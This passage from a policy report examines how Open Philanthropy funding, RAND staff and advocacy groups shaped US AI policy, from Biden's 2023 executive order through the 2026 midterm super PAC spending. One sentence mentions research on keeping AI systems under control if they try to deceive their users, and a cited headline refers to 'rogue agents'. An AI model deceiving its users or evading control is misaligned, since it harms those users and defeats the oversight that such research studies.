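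The gap is shorter for the January 2025 rule, because Anthropic was by then a major company with a public position on chips. Chhabra's later job there adds to the appearance of a conflict, but it would also be expected if he and the company had agreed all along. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) presented the company's case to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. He had led the Biden administration's export control policy. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*, he planned to say that the administration "did not take action that was decisive or rapid enough".

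### RAND and the AI executive order

Biden signed the AI executive order on October 30, 2023. Six weeks later, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that RAND had played a key role in it. By then Matheny had run RAND for over a year. He and Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist there, had both come from the NSC and the White House science office.

Cruz summarized Bordelon's article in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released. According to his summary, Alstott and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for Biden's AI executive order and were particularly involved in section 4, on safety and security. Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order. A RAND spokesperson described the help more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. In 2025, RAND told Fox News that Matheny himself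 had "no role" in crafting the order and that its researchers had supplied technical expertise when policymakers asked for it.

These statements are compatible if Matheny left the work to his staff. Both sides agree that RAND contributed but differ over how much of the final text it wrote. Bordelon told Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, that it was not necessarily unusual for Matheny and Alstott to go straight from the White House to a think tank that still worked closely with the government. He was more concerned about RAND's ties to effective altruism and its funding. He had also obtained audio of a meeting at which RAND employees raised similar worries.

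Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity in 2023, and Cruz put the total at $16 million. The larger gift was $10.5 million, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) dates it to October, the month Biden signed the order. RAND had already received a gift in April, so it did not need the October money to begin work on the order, although the timing looks bad.

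Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend the $10.5 million, much as it had trusted him at CSET. According to its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*, it gave him the same discretion over another $2.5 million, citing his work at CSET and in the White House. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* records a further $6 million for the RAND center that Alstott had directed, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records $2.5 million more in May 2025.

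RAND says this money does not influence the substance of its recommendations. Bordelon did not claim direct influence, but said Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions beyond the area it wanted grantees to study. In his view, think tanks all came to emphasize existential risk as a result, while people who doubted the evidence for it were reluctant to criticize such a large funder on the record. That is plausible but hard to test, because any critics it affects stay silent. RAND also depends much less on Open Philanthropy than CSET did, since it runs four research centers for the federal government.

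### Alstott's six recommendations

Cruz also told Matheny that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress. He was referring to *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), testimony given to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, about six weeks before Biden signed the order. Readers can check his claim against section 4 of the order, the part RAND worked on, in the Federal Register (2023).

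| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 of the order |
|---|---|
| Owners of very large computing clusters must report them, secure them and check who is using them for big training runs | Owners must report them. Commerce must propose rules for cloud companies to report foreign customers' training runs. No duty to secure clusters |
| Developers of frontier models must protect them from theft, perhaps above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations | Developers must tell the government what protections they have, above the same threshold. No required level of protection |
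| Independent assessors must review frontier models before, during and after training, and unsafe models could be held back | Developers must report the results of their safety tests. No independent review and no power to hold a model back |
| A safe harbor for companies and government to share safety problems | None |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA and of the machines that make it must check their customers | A framework to encourage customer checks, which federally funded researchers' suppliers must follow |
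| Sellers must screen DNA orders above a set length for dangerous sequences | The same framework encourages screening. No universal duty and no set length |

Cruz's claim is wrong if "captures" means "adopts". The order covers five of Alstott's six subjects but requires less on each than he asked for, and it omits the sixth, the safe harbor.

The biggest difference is in the third row. Alstott compared his proposed reviews to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches. At the hearing he said that after checking a model, government could give it "a green light or a red light", according to the transcript in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). That amounts to licensing. Matheny had called openly for a licensing regime that April, according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts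 warn* (2023). Critics of the network feared licensing most, and the order did not create it.

The White House may have rejected licensing, or it may have lacked the power to impose it. Biden based the reporting rules on the Defense Production Act, an emergency law from 1950, and a full licensing system would almost certainly have needed Congress to act. The order did tell the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating or overseeing models that could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, including possible requirements for safety evaluations. A supporter of licensing could have seen that as a first step.

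The shared threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used to train a model is the best textual evidence of a link between RAND and the order, because two groups working separately could easily have chosen different numbers. But the match doesn't show who had the number first. RAND may have given it to the White House, Alstott may have known what officials were already planning, or both may have taken it from other experts. Bordelon's report of written drafts is stronger evidence of influence than the similarity of the texts. Comparing those drafts with the final order would show which provisions RAND wrote.

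The same hearing also shows that Open Philanthropy's grantees did not always agree. Dewey Murdick, then head of CSET, testified beside Alstott, who warned that AI could eventually let one person cause a pandemic that killed millions. Murdick answered that the information needed to make dangerous pathogens was already easy to get, so other measures, such as screening DNA orders, were probably a higher priority. He said that superintelligent systems did not exist and that nobody really knew how to build them, but he wanted researchers to watch for signs of them. His own example of licensing was a permit for people who use certain AI models, similar to a driver's license.

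### Congress's questions about RAND

The first congressional challenge came on December 14, 2023, when six members of the House Science Committee, including its Republican chair and top Democrat, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up a new AI Safety Institute. NIST staff had told committee staff that the agency planned to give research grants to two outside groups, apparently without competition. The lawmakers objected to the secrecy of the plan and to the quality of much AI safety research.

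They did not name the groups. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reported that two anonymous sources told Politico one was RAND. The letter's footnotes cited a RAND study of AI and biological weapons as an example of work without academic peer review. NIST told Politico that it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions. It also confirmed receiving the letter and said it would respond "through the appropriate channels", according to a report carried by AIPressRoom.

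Cruz then wrote to RAND on September 13, 2024, and gave it two weeks to respond. Much of the letter is about online speech, and in it he accused RAND of helping the administration censor Americans. He also asked RAND to explain its role in the order in detail and to identify everyone who had worked on it. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) lists his five questions, including one about federal grants and contracts. The Examiner's 2026 article mentions no answer from RAND.

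Cruz described Matheny as a current member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. Matheny had left the trust in December 2023, but he was a member when Biden signed the order. The conflict that concerned Cruz was therefore real at that time, even if Matheny took no part in drafting the order.

Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In June 2026 he signed his own order, which expands voluntary government oversight of the most advanced models but does not require licensing. Some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This similarity makes it harder to attribute this kind of oversight to one network's access to the Biden White House, though it does not reduce RAND's part in the 2023 order.

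## Estimates of the money behind AI-risk advocacy and the argument over what it bought

A week after Politico described people working inside government offices, the news site Semafor covered organizations trying to influence those offices from outside. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023), published on October 20, 2023, reported that several well-funded AI policy groups had appeared in recent months, most of them linked to effective altruism.

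The links were often personal rather than financial. Of the three new groups in the article, only the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had a traceable connection to Open Philanthropy's money. Its funder, the think tank Rethink Priorities, had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy the year before to study AI governance. The entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend said he was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation himself, and the AI Policy Institute started with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. But Gastfriend had co-founded an effective altruism group at Harvard, and the AI Policy Institute's founder, Daniel Colson, had helped run a project to start such groups at every college. Colson was by then trying to distance himself from the movement.

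Matsakis also reported that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harms from future AI. One of its grantees, the Center for AI Safety, had just registered its first federal lobbyist, and the AI Policy Institute was planning to start lobbying. Biden signed the AI executive order ten days after the report, when the two groups' formal lobbying was only beginning.

### How the estimates grew

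Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a tech-culture researcher and critic of the AI-risk movement, has produced the best-known maps of the movement's funding, which cover hundreds of groups. She argues that a few donors paid for most of these groups, making the field "top down" rather than grassroots. In November 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) cited Weiss-Blatt's estimate that these donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI.

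Weiss-Blatt explained her figure of "over $1 billion" in a post saved in *Test Information Space*, an online collection of links. She began with two summaries of public data, one totaling $500 million and the other $883 million. Neither included $665 million for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Adding it brings the totals to about $1.17 billion and $1.55 billion.

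The Future of Life Institute accounts for 57 percent of the lower total and 43 percent of the higher one. Its $665 million came mostly from a gift of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, and receiving the gift does not mean it spent the money on advocacy. Weiss-Blatt wrote that Open Philanthropy was "by far" the largest donor. That can't be true of the lower total, which includes only $500 million besides the institute's money, but it could be true of the higher total or of later data.

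In October 2026, Weiss-Blatt put the total at $2.879 billion and attributed about $2.034 billion of it to Coefficient Giving. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, counted $5.9 billion already spent and another $37.8 billion pledged by a network centered on Coefficient Giving, according to a New York Post article quoted in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*.

The $5.9 billion probably includes a lot of money for other causes. Coefficient Giving has directed about $7 billion across all causes since 2014, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, and global health charities are due to receive about half of its 2026 giving. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid 2026), Coefficient Giving promised GiveWell's global health recommendations a total of $4.5 billion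 over three years, which is more than Weiss-Blatt's total for the whole AI-risk field.

Open Philanthropy's $105 million for CSET is a small part of all but the earliest of these totals.

| Estimate | Total | CSET grants as a share, if all are counted |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk by October 2023 | More than $330 million | Just under a third |
| Weiss-Blatt's lower sum | About $1.17 billion | 9% |
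| Weiss-Blatt's higher sum | About $1.55 billion | 7% |
| Coefficient Giving's part of Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 total | $2.034 billion | 5% |
| Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 total | $2.879 billion | 4% |
| Bull Moose Project, money already spent | $5.9 billion | 2% |

### What a total can say about the Biden years

Much of this money came too late to affect Biden's policies. If Open Philanthropy had spent little more than $330 million by October 2023, about five-sixths of the $2.034 billion either came later or belongs to categories that Matsakis did not count. Projected commitments are even weaker evidence of influence, because nobody has spent them yet. A dollar can also be counted twice if it passes from a donor to one nonprofit and then to another.

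These totals also combine very different activities. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving awarded $36.6 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to deceive their users. That grant is about a third as large as all the CSET awards combined, but it paid for technical research and came after Biden had left office.

Small grants can matter more than their size suggests. The $2.87 million that launched Horizon's first cohort is 0.1 percent of Weiss-Blatt's latest total, yet it put fellows in Senate offices while senators were writing AI bills. A dated list of grants to Washington policy groups would be more useful for measuring influence on Biden than a total for the whole field.

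### Sacks's claim about public opinion

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used the $1 billion figure in a November 2025 post on X to argue that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. He blamed Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" in particular. His evidence was polling in which 83 percent of respondents in China said AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States.

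The polling shows that the two countries differ but not why. China and the United States also have different governments, news media and job markets. Sacks would have a better case if he could show that American distrust rose along with the spending, or that people in otherwise similar countries trust AI more where donors have spent less.

Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it believed technology had greatly improved human life and that AI could speed up science and economic growth. It said AI also posed "unprecedented risks — a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum", and that the work it funded on those risks was nonpartisan. The statement addresses the suggestion that Open Philanthropy is hostile to technology, but not whether its grants changed public opinion.

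Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a newsletter about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, concerns that "are not the ones the billionaires talk about". He offered no polling of his own, but later events mostly support him. In November 2026, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and opponents commonly complain about electricity bills, water and pollution.

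Fear of catastrophe has probably contributed too. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026), Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen says that companies had underestimated public anger at data centers and at AI systems "that say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". Some of the most prominent warnings of catastrophe come from the AI companies themselves, so philanthropists are not solely responsible for them.

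Sacks's accusation also fits poorly with Deborah Raji's 2023 accusation that the network was distracting policymakers from present harms. If the donors' money mainly promoted fear of a distant catastrophe, it is unlikely to have caused public anger about jobs and data centers.

Adelstein also argued that wealthy people's belief in a serious risk "isn't an argument against it". He is right about whether the risk is real, which depends on the evidence. But Weiss-Blatt's point about money partly concerns why one view gets so much attention, and a donor can make a view more prominent whether or not it is correct.

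In Roytburg's account, Sacks named donors but did not accuse any particular member of Biden's AI staff. Senator Cruz and journalists made more specific accusations about those officials, and Ben Buchanan and RAND responded.

Sacks has his own connections to advocacy groups. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found a Utah filing that lists the three directors of a group campaigning against AI "red tape". Two of them are senior executives of Craft Ventures, the firm Sacks founded. The filing does not show that Sacks controls the group.

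### Spending on the other side

Companies had been lobbying against strict AI rules well before Sacks's post. IBM and Meta led the campaign that Politico described in 2024, which also included the chipmaker Nvidia and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Its lobbyists argued that strict safety rules would give China the lead in AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair of the House AI task force, called licensing "the wrong path" after months of conversations with IBM and its allies, and said other members were becoming more skeptical too.

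In August 2025, technology investors and executives greatly expanded their involvement in elections with Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the network started with about $100 million and that its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network's leaders used the supposed strength of the AI-risk movement to justify their own fundraising, saying that "a vast force" was trying to slow AI down and that they would be "the counterforce".

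Leading the Future had trouble turning its money into results. By mid-October 2026 it had spent only $28.4 million and had received no new donations in the previous quarter, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026). Brockman had withdrawn another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected.

The network's most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York, where it spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. Public First, a rival network substantially backed by Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

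According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), super PACs favoring light regulation had spent $27.9 million on these elections by November 6, and those favoring stronger rules had spent $44.4 million. The larger sum included both effective altruist money and spending by groups that draw on tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors and are mainly concerned with who controls AI.

Anthropic's money is especially hard to assign to one side. Gage counts it as AI-safety funding, while Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts it as industry money, part of the more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the midterms. Both descriptions are reasonable, since Anthropic sells AI models and also wants rules for them. Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit arm a total of $40 million, and Sledge reported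 that Anthropic had barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections.

Coefficient Giving's role in the election spending is less direct. Curi (2026) noted in *AI safety money floods into political races* that it has funded AI safety groups for years, but the election donors she named were mostly individual researchers, tech workers and investors.

The election results suggest that party mattered much more than AI money. Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered, including a South Carolina Senate race in which it spent $4.8 million. The Democrats Public First backed won and its Republicans mostly lost, in a year when Democrats did extremely well almost everywhere. Hashim (2026) writes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

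These elections give some reason to doubt that money easily changes opinions about AI, since Leading the Future began with more money than any rival and still faced a hostile public. However, they took place long after Biden's policies, so they cannot show what earlier grants achieved.

### How the funder has responded

Critics from the right often treat Open Philanthropy as a partisan donor. Shortly before Trump returned to office, Luke Muehlhauser, who led its grantmaking on AI policy, acknowledged in public comments that Good Ventures had said it was not the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He wrote that the boundaries were fuzzy and might change, and that Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such work to other donors. Good Ventures also funded work that involved Republicans, including Horizon's.

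Muehlhauser said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for conservative groups working on catastrophic AI risk, but that his team had found few proposals good enough to support. Another commenter replied that the funder was partly responsible for the shortage. This commenter estimated that Good Ventures supplied nearly all the money Open Philanthropy influenced, and argued that its reluctance to fund conservative groups would discourage people from starting them. Muehlhauser disputed the estimate, particularly for his own team. Either way, the main donors' preferences did affect which kinds of advocacy could get their money.

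Open Philanthropy changed its name in the same month as Sacks's post, but such a change would normally take much longer than a few weeks to plan. The organization remained associated with effective altruism under its new name. In September 2026, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that the effective altruism label had "a lot of baggage" but that the movement's goal of using reason and evidence to help others was still "pretty core" to the organization's work (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Many of its staff came from outside the movement, he said, though it still funded much of the movement's infrastructure.

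Berger also rejected the idea that Coefficient Giving was the "Anthropic Foundation". The question of its ties to Anthropic will become harder to avoid if Anthropic goes public, because the company's newly wealthy founders and employees are expected to give through Coefficient Giving. Some of the money for scrutinizing AI companies would then come from people whose wealth depends on one of those companies.

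Berger responded fairly openly to the charge that a few donors built the field from the top down. He thought philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical case but might never win a majority of votes. In AI, he said, it could build technical expertise before governments were ready to regulate, and the people it trained could "then get hired by the regulators down the line". Open Philanthropy had endorsed much the same plan when it launched CSET.
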